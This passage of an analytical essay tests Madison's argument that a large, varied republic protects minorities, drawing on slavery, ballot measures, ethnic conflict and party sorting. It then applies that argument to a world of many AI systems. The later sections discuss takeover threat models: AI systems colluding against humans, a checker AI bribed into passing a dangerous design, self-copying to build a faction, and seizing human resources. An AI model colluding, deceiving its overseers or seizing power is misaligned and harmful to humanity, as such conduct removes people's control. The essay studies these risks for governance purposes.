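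It is less clear that a country's size is to blame. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* describes strikingly similar patterns of unequal representation in the United States and Europe, where most countries are much smaller. This is evidence against the idea that representation is far more unequal in a large republic, although these studies compare income groups rather than small, well-organised lobbies.

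Still, the obstacles that Madison valued help any small group that can act together, whether its members are steel firms or AI systems. Such a group can get its way without a majority as long as the majority stays unorganised, which becomes more likely as the country gets larger and more varied. Once the steel firms have their tariff, the same obstacles protect it from repeal. This is a practical example of Dahl's objection that such obstacles stop good majorities as well as bad ones.

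The danger depends on how many people are harmed and how badly. People can live with a loss of $5 each, and a severe harm to millions would probably provoke them to organise, as Truman expected. The worst case is a compact minority whose victims are also few, such as a factory that poisons the water of one poor district. The victims have too few votes to stop it, and the majority has no stake in doing so.

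## Have larger and more varied societies protected their minorities?

Madison expected oppressive majorities to be rarer in the Union than in its separate states, and slavery and segregation are the longest test of that prediction in American history. When he presented his theory to the Constitutional Convention on 6 June 1787, he said of slavery that a mere difference of colour had become the ground of "the most oppressive dominion ever exercised by man over man".

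### Slavery and the size of states

Slavery rested on state law, and the pattern of abolition partly fits Madison's theory. By 1804 every northern state had abolished slavery or begun to, while the southern states kept it until the Civil War. Slaveholders controlled South Carolina, but in 1860 the whole country had only about 400,000 slaveholders among 31 million people, and they could not have imposed slavery on Massachusetts.

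Size does not explain which states gave up slavery, however. Rhode Island, the smallest state and Madison's standard example of majority oppression, passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1784. Virginia, then the most populous state, still had slavery eighty years later. The motive to keep slavery was more common in Virginia, where planters held much of their wealth in enslaved people, than in Rhode Island, where most voters did not. Rhode Island's merchants did have a motive to continue the slave trade, and they kept shipping captives from Africa for another two decades.

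Slavery was sometimes the rule of a minority over a majority. Enslaved people made up 57 per cent of South Carolina's population in 1860 and could have outvoted everyone else if they had been allowed to vote. Black men did vote after the Civil War, until the southern states removed most of them from the electorate. Mississippi, whose population was about 58 per cent Black, adopted a poll tax and a literacy test in 1890. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,334 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. White majorities among the remaining voters could then pass and keep Jim Crow segregation laws "by regular vote". Federalist 10 takes the electorate as given, but people who control a government can choose an electorate in which they are the majority.

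### Why the nation took so long to act

Madison's theory suggests that if most Americans had no stake in slavery or segregation, the national government would at least not have supported them. Before the Civil War, it often supported slavery. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made officials in free states help return people who had escaped, denied those people a jury, and paid the federal commissioner who heard the case $10 for ordering a return but only $5 for refusing one. Few northern voters gained anything from this, but Congress passed the act as part of a compromise that also admitted California as a free state, a large-scale example of logrolling.

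After the 1870s the national government mostly did nothing. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of congressional elections, which would have helped Black southerners vote. The Senate set it aside a few months later, when several western Republicans who wanted the government to coin more silver joined the southern Democrats. Between 1922 and 1940 the House also passed three bills against lynching, but the Senate passed none of them.

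Southern senators, with help from others, blocked these bills by filibuster, talking for so long that no vote could take place. When supporters of an anti-lynching bill tried twice to end a filibuster in 1938, they failed to win even a simple majority, although a Gallup poll had found about seven in ten Americans in favour of such a law. President Franklin Roosevelt had explained his silence by saying that southerners chaired the important committees and would block the rest of his programme. This is a clear case of Dahl's objection, because a national majority had a just aim and the bargaining that a varied country requires helped to defeat it.

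Congress intervened decisively in two periods. In the 1860s, with the seceded states' members absent and the army occupying the South, it proposed constitutional amendments that abolished slavery, promised equal protection of the laws and barred racial restrictions on voting. Black southerners kept most of the new rights only while the national government enforced them. In 1964 the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act by 73 votes to 27, with the support of only one of the 22 senators from the former Confederacy. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and within about two years the share of eligible Black Mississippians registered to vote rose from 7 to 60 per cent.

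Both interventions support part of Madison's theory, because majorities drawn mainly from outside the South overruled southern majorities. The senators of 1964 also resembled the jury that Carey hoped for, since most of them represented people who gained little from segregation. But such senators had ignored the treatment of Black southerners for most of a century. They acted after millions of Black southerners had moved to northern cities where they could vote, and after television had shown the police attacking peaceful protesters. Size and variety cannot explain why Congress acted in 1964 but not in 1938, because the country was about as large and varied in both years.

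These episodes also suggest that a large republic does little for a minority inside one state unless the larger society can overrule that state. Madison wanted a national veto over state laws for this purpose. The Fourteenth Amendment eventually gave Congress and the federal courts a power that can work similarly. Kastellec's *Judicial Federalism and Representation* describes the courts as setting a federal "floor". States that protect a right less than the floor requires must raise their protection, while states already above it are unaffected.

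National majorities have also oppressed minorities directly, especially very small ones. Congress authorised the removal of American Indians from the Southeast in 1830, when white settlers wanted their land, and barred Chinese labourers from entering the country in 1882. In 1942 the army confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them citizens. Hawaii was closer to the fighting, but the authorities there detained fewer than 2,000. People of Japanese descent made up more than a third of Hawaii's population, and the economy needed their labour. Having many other groups in the country did not help the Japanese Americans of California, because none of those groups had much to lose by their removal.

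### Votes on minority rights

Few historical cases are similar enough to compare, so political scientists have studied ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law. In *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, Gamble (1997) collected more than three decades of American votes on housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, official-English laws and AIDS policy. Voters approved 78 per cent of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, compared with about a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

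Gamble's figures suggest that majorities readily restrict minorities' rights when they vote on those rights directly, as Madison feared. The figures probably overstate how hostile a typical electorate is, though, since campaigners prefer to propose measures where they expect to win. They are also little help in judging representative government. *Majority Rule* (Lewis, 2008) notes that testing whether legislatures protect minorities better requires comparing direct votes with what legislatures did.

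Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied to Gamble in *Direct Democracy and Minority Rights* (1998) with an argument taken from Federalist 10. They found that small jurisdictions were more likely than large ones to vote against the minority on gay rights measures. Lewis also cites their finding that statewide measures against gay rights passed less often than other statewide initiatives.

In 1992 Oregon voters rejected, by about 56 per cent to 44, a measure that would have required the government to discourage homosexuality. Its sponsors then proposed local versions in about two dozen towns and counties, and most of them passed. The measure's supporters were a minority of voters in the state but a majority in many parts of it, as Madison would have expected. But the sponsors had picked places where the statewide measure had done well, so the local results do not show that small communities are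 less tolerant on average.

Combining many places into one electorate also protects a minority only when the average voter opposes the restriction. In 2004, when about 60 per cent of Americans opposed same-sex marriage, thirteen states, including Oregon, voted on constitutional amendments to ban it, and all thirteen amendments passed. This fits the earlier model, in which adding groups makes oppression almost certain if each group is more likely than not to favour it.

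Representatives had not resisted this majority either. In 1996 Congress, the largest legislature in the country, passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages and allowed states to refuse to recognise those performed in other states. The House passed it by 342 to 67 and the Senate by 85 to 14. This encouraged state legislatures to act. Lewis counts sixteen states that enacted their own bans that year and nine more in 1997, and notes that most such bans came from legislatures rather than ballot measures.

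#### Does variety help?

Studies of laws that make English a state's only official language come closer to testing the effect of variety itself. Lewis describes two, by Deborah Schildkraut and Robert Preuhs, which found that as a state's foreign-born population grew, such laws became less likely if the state had no ballot initiatives and more likely if it did.

One explanation is that a larger minority has more votes, which legislators want, but its growth is also more visible, which may alarm the majority. Legislators have to weigh both, whereas in a popular vote the alarmed majority can win outright. Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, gives a further reason. Voters judge a candidate on party, past performance and many other things besides views on a minority, while a ballot measure about a minority focuses voters on that group and little else. It therefore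 removes the competition among interests that Madison relied on. Donovan adds that campaigners often use such votes to reverse what minorities have won in legislatures and courts.

In 1964, voters in California, already the most populous state, voted almost two to one for a ballot measure that overturned a law against racial discrimination in housing. The vote came four months after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, and the courts later struck the measure down. Dyck and Lascher examined the state's ballot initiatives from 1946 to 2016 and found 15 that aimed to restrict the rights of racial, ethnic, language, sexual or ideological minorities, and only one that aimed to expand civil rights.

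Even so, California's racial and ethnic minorities do not lose most votes on ballot measures. Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch found that they were no more likely than white voters to lose overall, and concluded that critics had exaggerated the harm. But in *Are There Winners and Losers*, Hajnal and Louch report that Latinos and Asian Americans were considerably less likely than white voters to win on measures about race and ethnicity, such as those on undocumented immigrants, affirmative action and bilingual education. Cross-cutting divisions can therefore let a group win its share of votes on issues such as taxes and parks without protecting it on the questions that affect it most. Hajnal and Louch doubt that requiring a supermajority would help, because it would also make it harder to pass measures these groups wanted.

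Researchers still disagree about how much direct democracy adds to the danger for minorities. Lewis compared states with and without it on seven policies and concluded that it tends to put minorities at greater risk, though perhaps only when the public is unsympathetic to them. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* quotes Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, who found that it made no significant difference to gay rights policies "one way or the other". On either view, the majority's opinion of the minority matters a great deal.

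The later history of same-sex marriage supports this. According to *Marriage Equality's Lessons* (Eskridge, 2021), the number of states that allowed it rose from two in January 2009 to thirty-five in January 2015, and the Supreme Court extended it to the rest that June. Gay Americans had not become a much larger group, but Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 60 per cent in 2015, and federal judges imposed it on many states whose voters had banned it. The variety of the states did help in one way, because Massachusetts could allow same-sex marriage in 2004, when most of the country was opposed, which let other Americans see what followed.

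### How large is the largest group?

Comparisons across countries can test whether the relative size of groups affects how they treat each other. The political scientist Daniel Posner studied an unusually clean case in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004). Colonial administrators drew the border between Zambia and Malawi through the lands of two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas. The cultural differences between them are the same on both sides, but they are political allies in Zambia and adversaries in Malawi.

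Posner surveyed neighboring villages of each people on opposite sides of the Malawi-Zambia border. About three in five respondents in Malawi said they would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, compared with about one in five in Zambia. Just over half in Malawi said they would not marry a member of the other group, compared with about a quarter in Zambia.

His explanation is the groups' share of each country's population. Chewas and Tumbukas are both large shares of Malawi's population, so a politician there can build a national following by appealing to one against the other. Zambia had about as many people as Malawi but many more ethnic groups, and Chewas and Tumbukas were each too small a share of the country to be worth mobilising in this way. In Zambia, the two peoples vote together as "Easterners" against rival blocs from other regions.

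The contrast is good evidence for Madison's view that variety helps, because two peoples with the same customs quarrel less where each is a smaller share of the country. It does not show that a larger population would help without more variety. The alliance in Zambia also supports Hamilton's prediction that people without small interests in common would combine around larger regional ones. The study covers only one border, and Malawi's own history included thirty years under a president, Hastings Banda, who favoured Chewa culture. The survey also measured hostility rather than oppression, although hostility probably makes oppression easier.

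#### Measuring divided societies

Research on civil war covers many more countries. In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler studied wars between 1960 and 1999 and found that a country's risk of civil war was roughly twice as high when its largest ethnic group made up between 45 and 90 per cent of the population. Apart from this effect, which they called ethnic dominance, more varied societies seemed to be safer than uniform ones.

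In *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005), José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol distinguished two measures that are easy to confuse. Fractionalisation is the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups. It equals 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is each group's share of the population, and it keeps rising as groups multiply. Polarisation equals 4Σ*p*²(1 − *p*) and is highest when there are two groups of equal size. The table applies both formulas to invented societies.

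| Groups in the society | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| One of 90%, one of 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| One of 60%, one of 40% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Two of 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One of 50%, ten of 5% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Ten of 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| A hundred of 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 |

In a study of 138 countries, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that polarisation made civil war more likely, while fractionalisation had no clear effect. This is close to what Madison would have predicted, since a society with a hundred small groups is very fractionalised but hardly polarised.

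However, civil war is an imperfect measure of the majority tyranny Madison feared, because an oppressed minority may be too weak to rebel. American segregation, for example, caused no civil war in the twentieth century. The first and fifth societies in the table have the same polarisation, but a minority of 10 per cent facing a united 90 per cent is in a far weaker position than any one of ten equal groups.

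Later research has also made the statistical pattern less certain. *Beyond Greed and Grievance* (2009), by Collier, Hoeffler and Dominic Rohner, used newer data and found that more fractionalised societies faced a higher risk of civil war, reversing Collier and Hoeffler's earlier result. In *Ethnicity and Conflict* (2012), Joan Esteban, Laura Mayoral and Debraj Ray argued that the effect of social divisions depends on what the groups are fighting over. Polarisation matters more when one side's victory settles the issue for everybody, as with an official religion. Fractionalisation matters more when the winners divide the prize among themselves, as with oil revenue, because a small group has fewer people to share it with. Madison's argument had the same weakness in the Virginia dispute over a tax for Christian teachers, where several sects could share the benefits.

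In *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (2009), Andreas Wimmer, Lars-Erik Cederman and Brian Min argued that counting a country's ethnic groups leaves out most of what matters, because two countries with the same groups can differ greatly in whom they exclude from power. They recorded which ethnic groups had a share of national power in each country since 1946, and found that rebellion was more likely where the government excluded a large part of the population on ethnic grounds.

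Northern Ireland fits both the older findings and this one. Protestants made up about two-thirds of the population when the province received its own parliament in 1921, and their party governed without interruption until 1972. Most residents of Londonderry were Catholic, but the ward boundaries gave Protestants control of the city council. The UK Parliament, which had a far larger and more varied electorate, could have intervened, but for more than forty years it declined even to debate the province's internal affairs. It took over the government only after widespread violence. As in the American South, the larger society was less oppressive than the smaller one but was slow to use its power.

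India offers better evidence that many competing groups can protect a minority. State governments there control the police, who can usually stop a riot if ordered to. In *Votes and Violence* (2004), Steven Wilkinson found that state governments did more to prevent attacks on Muslims where many parties competed for power, because some of those parties needed Muslim votes to win. Where two parties divided the Hindu vote and could win without Muslims, the police did less. Muslims' value as coalition partners protected them more than the number of groups did. Slaves, disfranchised Black southerners and Northern Ireland's Catholics did not have that value.

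### Parties that assemble majorities in advance

Madison assumed that a new majority would have to form on each question. With national parties, planters and fishermen who have never met may already belong to the same majority when a bill comes up.

For much of the twentieth century, American parties were too divided internally to act as single factions. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 shows how this could help a minority. In the Senate, 46 Democrats and 27 Republicans voted for it, and 21 Democrats and 6 Republicans voted against. Neither party's supporters could have overcome a filibuster alone. But the same divisions had protected segregation in the 1930s, when northern Democrats needed southern Democrats' votes for their other legislation. Cross-cutting divisions make it harder to form any lasting majority, including one that would end an injustice.

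The parties have since come to overlap much less. The Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that 144 House Republicans had less conservative voting records than the most conservative Democrat in 1971 and 1972, and that by the early 2000s none did. Lilliana Mason's *Uncivil Agreement* (2018) describes a similar change among voters, whose religion, race and ideology increasingly match their party. People are now less likely to worship alongside political opponents, and Mason found that those whose identities align with their party feel angrier towards the other party, even when their policy views are moderate.

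This weakens the restraint that Truman expected from overlapping memberships. It also reduces the number of sides, since a country with as many occupations, churches and regions as before may now divide the same way on every issue. Hochschild (2003), in *Pluralism, Identity Politics, and Coalitions*, quotes a 1792 note in which Madison looked to "an equilibrium in the interests & passions of the Society itself" for stability. Two parties of nearly equal size are also in equilibrium, but this kind of equilibrium scores highest on Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's measure of polarisation.

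The Liberal Patriot's *What Can Federalist No. 10 Teach Us About Contemporary Politics?* describes the change as the loss of a Madisonian safeguard. It counts only 11 states without unified one-party control in 2023, and notes that one party also tends to dominate within each state's cities or countryside. In a state that one party always wins, that party's opponents may be a permanent minority of the kind Madison worried about in Rhode Island.

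The danger is smaller nationally, since control of Congress and the presidency has changed hands often, and a party that expects to lose the next election has some reason to leave its opponents' rights alone. It is also hard to show that sorting has made oppression more common, because the American parties were least sorted in the middle of the twentieth century, when millions of Black southerners could not vote.

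### When distance stops mattering

Better communication, like parties, was a way around Madison's barriers. In Federalist 10, Madison had seen a small territory as the danger. But in *Public Opinion*, his 1791 essay in the *National Gazette*, he wrote that where a country's territory is too large, communication that in effect shrinks it is "favorable to liberty".

Madison opens the essay by calling public opinion "the real sovereign" in every free country. He thought a government had to obey public opinion where it was settled but could influence it where it was not. He had once dismissed bills of rights as useless against majorities, but he now argued that a declaration of rights could restrain a government by becoming part of what the public believed. On this view, a minority's protection depends partly on what the majority has learned to regard as wrong. A change in what the majority regarded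 as wrong also made same-sex couples safer in 2015 than in 2004.

*Madison v. Hamilton* (Sheehan, 2004) places the essay in a series of 19 articles that Madison wrote against Hamilton's policies. Hamilton preferred citizens to trust their government and leave it alone, while Madison wanted them to communicate and form a united public voice. Sheehan argues that Madison still recognized the danger of majorities, and that he used "public opinion" to mean the result of long discussion across the whole community, not a sum of passing passions. Hamilton thought that encouraging such a voice would weaken the framers' checks on majorities.

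If Sheehan is right, Madison still relied on distance, but now to slow citizens down enough to think rather than to keep them apart. Faster communication threatens that delay as much as it threatens the separation.

Cheap mail helped scattered opponents of slavery in the United States act together, but a local majority in Charleston blocked their mail. The country had 75 post offices in 1790 and more than 13,000 by 1840. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society used this network to send pamphlets to prominent white southerners. A mob in Charleston seized and burned the pamphlets, and the Postmaster General let southern postmasters stop delivering such material.

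*Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, measured how much the social network VK helped people to act together in the protests that followed Russia's disputed election of 2011. VK had spread first to the home towns of people who happened to study alongside its founder, so some of the differences between cities in the number of users were accidental. The study used these differences to estimate the network's effect, and found that a 10 per cent increase in users raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. VK did not make people more critical of the government, and its users supported the government somewhat more. It seems to have increased protest by making it easier to organise.

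They also found fewer protests in cities where users were divided between VK and Facebook. Madison's obstacle can therefore remain online if people use separate networks, but here it hindered protests against those in office, the kind of action he hoped a republic would leave possible.

Easier communication can help people with worse aims too. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), found that when hostile posts about refugees became more common in Germany, attacks on refugees rose most in towns with heavy Facebook use. This pattern weakened when a town's internet service failed. The attackers were a tiny minority, so this is evidence about how communication helps people act together, but it doesn't show how majorities behave.

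*From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin, came closer to testing Madison's claim that a majority in a large country may fail to "discover their own strength". Shortly before the 2016 election, the researchers offered people in strongly Republican states a payment if they agreed to a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Just over half agreed when they expected the choice to stay private, but only about a third did when they thought someone might learn of it. This difference disappeared when the researchers first told participants that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. The number who agreed in private did not rise, so the news seems to have changed what people thought their neighbours would accept rather than what they wanted themselves.

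## Can an argument about citizens be applied to AI systems?

Several writers have compared the American Constitution to a world of many AI systems, in which no system could dominate because the others would check it. Most cite Madison, but they usually borrow his argument for dividing power among offices, not the extended-republic argument of Federalist 10.

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, treats large human institutions as superintelligences, meaning agents far more capable than any one person. It says that Madison was "terrified of the value alignment problem", the problem of making something powerful want what people want. In its account, the framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions with conflicting aims against one another, rather than trying to design an institution with perfect aims.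 The chapter recommends a similar framework for AI, in which many systems with different goals trade with one another and with people.

It also gives a reason closer to Federalist 10. A system that is only a small part of the world depends on others for most of what it wants, so it has an interest in keeping the rules that make trade safe. It loses that interest if it becomes almost as big as the rest of the world. The chapter concludes that as long as all dealings are voluntary, people need not worry about what AI systems want, even if the systems want more resources.

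Later advocates have been more cautious. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims only that people have neglected the possibility of a future with many AI systems, and it concedes that there might always be some system attempting a takeover. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks power is more likely to be spread stably among many AI agents than held by a single dominant one, partly because hardware is hard to scale and competitors are close together. If he is wrong, Madison's argument will not apply, because there will be no variety of systems.

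### Offices and interests

Madison's two arguments are easy to confuse because Federalist 51 contains both. As Teaching American History points out, the essay's famous argument is that officials need "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the other branches, and the argument about variety is an addition to it. The first argument requires only a few offices, but they must be well designed, while the second requires many groups with different interests and could work even if the offices were badly designed.

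Most proposals for AI are of the first kind. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that "Power must check power". In its examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI reviews the executive's risk assessments. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) would give AI systems a personal motive to do such work. They would be separate individuals, outside the control of any one corporation or state, and would earn memory or processing power by exposing one another's faults. *Contemplating artificial intelligence* (Brin, 2026) also calls for a wide diversity of AI types, but mainly so that they can hold one another accountable.

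In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply Madison to society as a whole. They argue that some AI systems now work less like tools than like a fourth actor beside people, the state and private enterprises, because the other three have to adjust to the systems' decisions. They cite Federalist 10 and Federalist 51, but their remedies come from the separation of powers and federalism. The remedies include local vetoes over the use of AI, expiry dates on its authority to make decisions, and independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence.

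Four actors are too few for Madison's argument about variety, since any three could combine against the fourth. Treating AI as one actor also leaves open whether different AI systems would act together. *The Digital Gorilla* acknowledges that there are many AI actors with different designs and uses, but its map of power groups them all as one.

The two arguments are still connected, because dividing offices among AI systems requires some difference in their interests. An AI auditor protects people only if it does not gain from the conduct it should report. If two systems both seek more computing power than their owners allow, appointing one to watch the other may achieve little.

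### Who are the citizens?

The table sets out how Madison's terms might carry over.

| Term in Federalist 10 | Among citizens | Among AI systems and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | One person | One copy of a model, or all the copies that work towards the same end |
| Vote | One each, and more than half decide | Control of computing power, money, weapons or information |
| Majority faction | More than half of those who decide | Any group that the others cannot or will not stop |
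| Endangered minority | Citizens whose votes others may need later | Humans, who may be numerous but weak |
| How a faction grows | It persuades more people | It persuades other systems, or runs more copies of itself |

The first row is difficult to apply because it is unclear what counts as one AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They count any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if its parts do not seriously compete with each other. By that definition, a million copies of a model that work towards one end are one citizen, but two copies that negotiate for rival companies and really pursue those companies' interests may be two. The number can also change quickly. Evans and colleagues note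 that an agent can split into several versions, give each a part of a task and then recombine the results.

Copying weakens one of the main obstacles Madison saw to a tyrannical majority. A sect with 10 per cent of the population can become a majority only by converting other people, who may refuse or expose the plan. An AI system with 10 per cent of the world's computing power could grow by acquiring hardware and running more copies of itself. If the copies shared its goal, it would not have to persuade them, and they would have little reason to betray it.

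Copying has limits. It takes chips and electricity, which other parties can monitor, and copies with different experiences may develop different goals. Still, a society of AI systems would need rules about who may run copies and how many, much as a republic needs rules about who may vote. Brin suggests letting a system that grows and behaves well reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, so that competition stays fair.

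### When force replaces votes

AI systems cannot vote, so if they ever threaten humans, they will do so through what they control. In *Vices*, Madison remarked that a third of the population might overpower the rest if it had the money and the military skill. That remark fits AI systems better than the vote count he used in Federalist 10, which would imply that humans have nothing to fear from them.

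This changes how many AI systems it takes to cause serious harm. Suppose each system has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to seriously harm humans. The table compares a world where harm requires a majority of systems with one where a single system could cause it, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus. The figures are illustrative.

| Number of systems | Chance that more than half are willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
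|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 11 | under 0.1% | 69% |
| 101 | practically zero | over 99.9% |

Adding AI systems makes people safer in the first world and less safe in the second. Madison expected majorities to outvote minority factions, but among AI systems a minority faction might be the main danger.

Most cases would probably fall in between, with a few systems able to do great harm unless others stopped them. Suppose all AI systems together have 100 units of strength and humans have 10. A group of systems with 15 units can defeat the humans if the systems with the other 85 do nothing. But if systems with 10 of those 85 units help the humans, the humans' side is stronger, 20 to 15. Uninvolved members of an assembly could defeat the plan simply by voting no, but uninvolved AI systems would have to risk something of their own to help the humans, so what they would gain by helping matters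 a great deal.

*The Polarity Problem* describes a thought experiment that raises the same issue. Each new AGI (an AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's) has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, and the reader has to choose between one dominant AGI and a large population of them. A single AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being a friendly ruler. With 20 AGIs whose chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one is friendly, but on average only two will be. Humans would usually have an ally, but their allies would almost never be a majority. The larger population is safer only if the unfriendly systems fail to combine, or if a few friendly ones are enough to protect people.

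### An order that leaves humans out

*Gaming the Future* assumes that the framework of voluntary cooperation will include humans. A 2022 reply on the blog Bayesian Investor questions this. It says that the Constitution works partly because politicians have limited ability to collude, and that AI systems will probably cooperate better with one another than with humans. They might respect every rule among themselves and still treat humans as an unchecked government would. The reply compares humans to cats, which are quite good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care, but have no say in whether people spay them.

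Yudkowsky (2022) had put the point more strongly in *AGI Ruin*, writing that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In one of his examples, an AI that wants paperclips has to check the designs of an AI that wants staples. The designer offers the checker half the universe if it lets a dangerous design through. This is logrolling, and it defeats the division of offices even though the officials want different things.

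In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs that agree not to touch each other's property without negotiating first. The AIs could keep that bargain without recognising that humans own most of the Earth, if humans are too weak to put up much of a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that robbing humans would not give an AI a reputation as a thief, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hen. They also expect AIs to have ways of checking one another's honesty that humans could not use.

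If they are right, even complete variety among AI systems might not protect people. Madison relied on most groups having either nothing to gain from an oppressive plan or something to lose. But every AI system might gain a share of what humans own, whatever it wanted to do with that share. This resembles the earlier case of a country that confiscates the property of a small, rich group.

The comparison with the hen is imperfect, though, because AI systems that work in the economy would make agreements with people and companies, which hens cannot do. If a system broke such an agreement as soon as the other side became weak, other systems that might one day be weak themselves would have reason to notice how it treats weak partners.

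#### The colonial parallel

Colonial history shows that rivals can divide a third party's property without becoming friends. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. In 1900, eight countries sent troops to Beijing to put down the Boxer uprising. Two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war four years later. Rivalry among European powers often failed to protect other countries from them.

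Some of those quarrels did protect people, however. Britain and France left central Siam independent as a buffer between their colonies, although both took territory from its edges. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with the help of modern rifles acquired from European suppliers. Native nations around the Great Lakes bargained with both France and Britain, and lost much of their leverage when France gave up its claims there in 1763. Rivalry among strong powers seems to have helped weaker peoples when they had something to offer or could get weapons from one power to resist another.

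An important difference is that AI systems begin inside human institutions, on machines that people built and can still switch off, whereas European armies arrived from outside with better weapons and their own supplies.

### What humans bring to the bargain

*The Digital Gorilla* lists some of the controls humans now have over AI systems. People can refuse to use a system, companies control its training data and can limit its abilities, and states can ban it, nationalise it or require a kill switch. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how the British government used an algorithm to set grades after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams in 2020, then abandoned the algorithm after a public outcry. They also warn that systems become hard to remove once an organisation has rebuilt its procedures around them. When Britain's welfare department flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible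 fraud, it paused only parts of the system responsible. Neither system resisted being switched off, so these cases show that people can reverse a decision to rely on AI, but not that they could overcome a system that resisted.

Human control may also weaken as AI improves. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, on OpenAI's blog, Ball (2026) argues that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can fight, administer and produce the state's revenue, rulers may no longer need most people's consent. Ball cites Madison in support of a balance of power in which no small group of actors can dominate the rest. His worry applies both to humans who command AI systems and to AI systems that nobody commands. In either case, ordinary people could lose their bargaining power even if they kept their votes.

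Foresight Institute argues that trade also protects humans. Even if AI systems become better than people at everything, both sides can gain if each specialises in what it does relatively well. That is sound economics, but it compares trade only with no trade, and AI systems could also steal. Suppose a person's work is worth 1 unit a day to an AI system, and the land and energy that support the person would be worth 5 units a day to the system in other uses. Trade is then better for the system only if taking the land and energy would cost it more than 4 units a day.

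*AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that humans and misaligned AGIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disempower the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. It proposes giving AI systems certain legal rights to avoid this outcome. These rights would be most useful while humans can still enforce the law against both sides.

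Others expect less conflict to begin with. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that the usual analogies, such as sparrows raising an owl, aren't the only ones possible, and that groups with different aims can also settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. But indifference might not be safe. Bayesian Investor notes that a large enough population of AI systems could restrict biological life through its waste heat, even if none of the systems intended harm.

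#### Would AI systems fear being next?

An AI system that helps to destroy humans would afterwards have to coexist with partners that have shown they will destroy weaker parties. The weakest system would then be in the position humans had been in, so it might prefer to defend the existing order.

Whether this protects humans depends on how much strength they would add. Suppose system A has 50 units of strength, B has 30, C has 15 and humans have 10, and the stronger side always wins. With humans on their side, B and C have 55 units and can hold off A. Without humans, B and C have only 45, and A can dominate both. B and C therefore have a good reason to protect humans, whatever they think of them. If humans had only 2 units, the total would be 47, still less than A's 50, and B and C would gain nothing by defending humans.

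This is much like Wilkinson's finding that Muslims in India were safer when parties needed their votes. It suggests that humans should try to remain useful allies, and that a close balance among AI systems is more likely to help them than a large number of systems.

AI systems would also lose the fear of being next if they could bind themselves to spare one another, which depends on how well they can organise. Even without such guarantees, they might treat the difference between AI systems and humans as an obvious place to stop, much as colonial powers often applied one set of rules to one another and a different set to the people they colonised.

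### Can humans combine in their own defence?

Madison's upper limit on the size of a republic also applies to a world of many AI systems, because whatever keeps the systems from combining may also keep humans from combining against them.

Humans start at a disadvantage because there are about eight billion of them in nearly 200 countries, and many of their governments distrust one another. Suppose ten countries each rely on different AI systems, and all ten come to think the systems are dangerous. A country that shut down its systems alone would lose income and perhaps military strength, and would still face the danger from the other nine countries' systems. Each country might therefore keep its systems running, even if all ten would prefer a joint shutdown. The American states had the same problem in the 1780s when Congress asked them for money.

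If there were only one AI system and it was dangerous, everyone would have the same system to switch off. With hundreds of systems, each owner has a reason to insist that their own is safe, and regulators have more to inspect. Variety among AI systems can therefore divide the people who depend on them. But a single system has no rivals that might warn people about it or help them oppose it. Madison preferred a republic of moderate size, and a moderate number of AI systems may similarly be best, but nobody knows what that number is.

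AI may also make it harder for people to discover that they agree, a difficulty Madison saw in large countries. *The Digital Gorilla* warns that AI systems can shape what citizens see before public institutions have noticed a new story. If people learn about one another mainly through such systems, members of a worried majority might not realise that most people share their concern.

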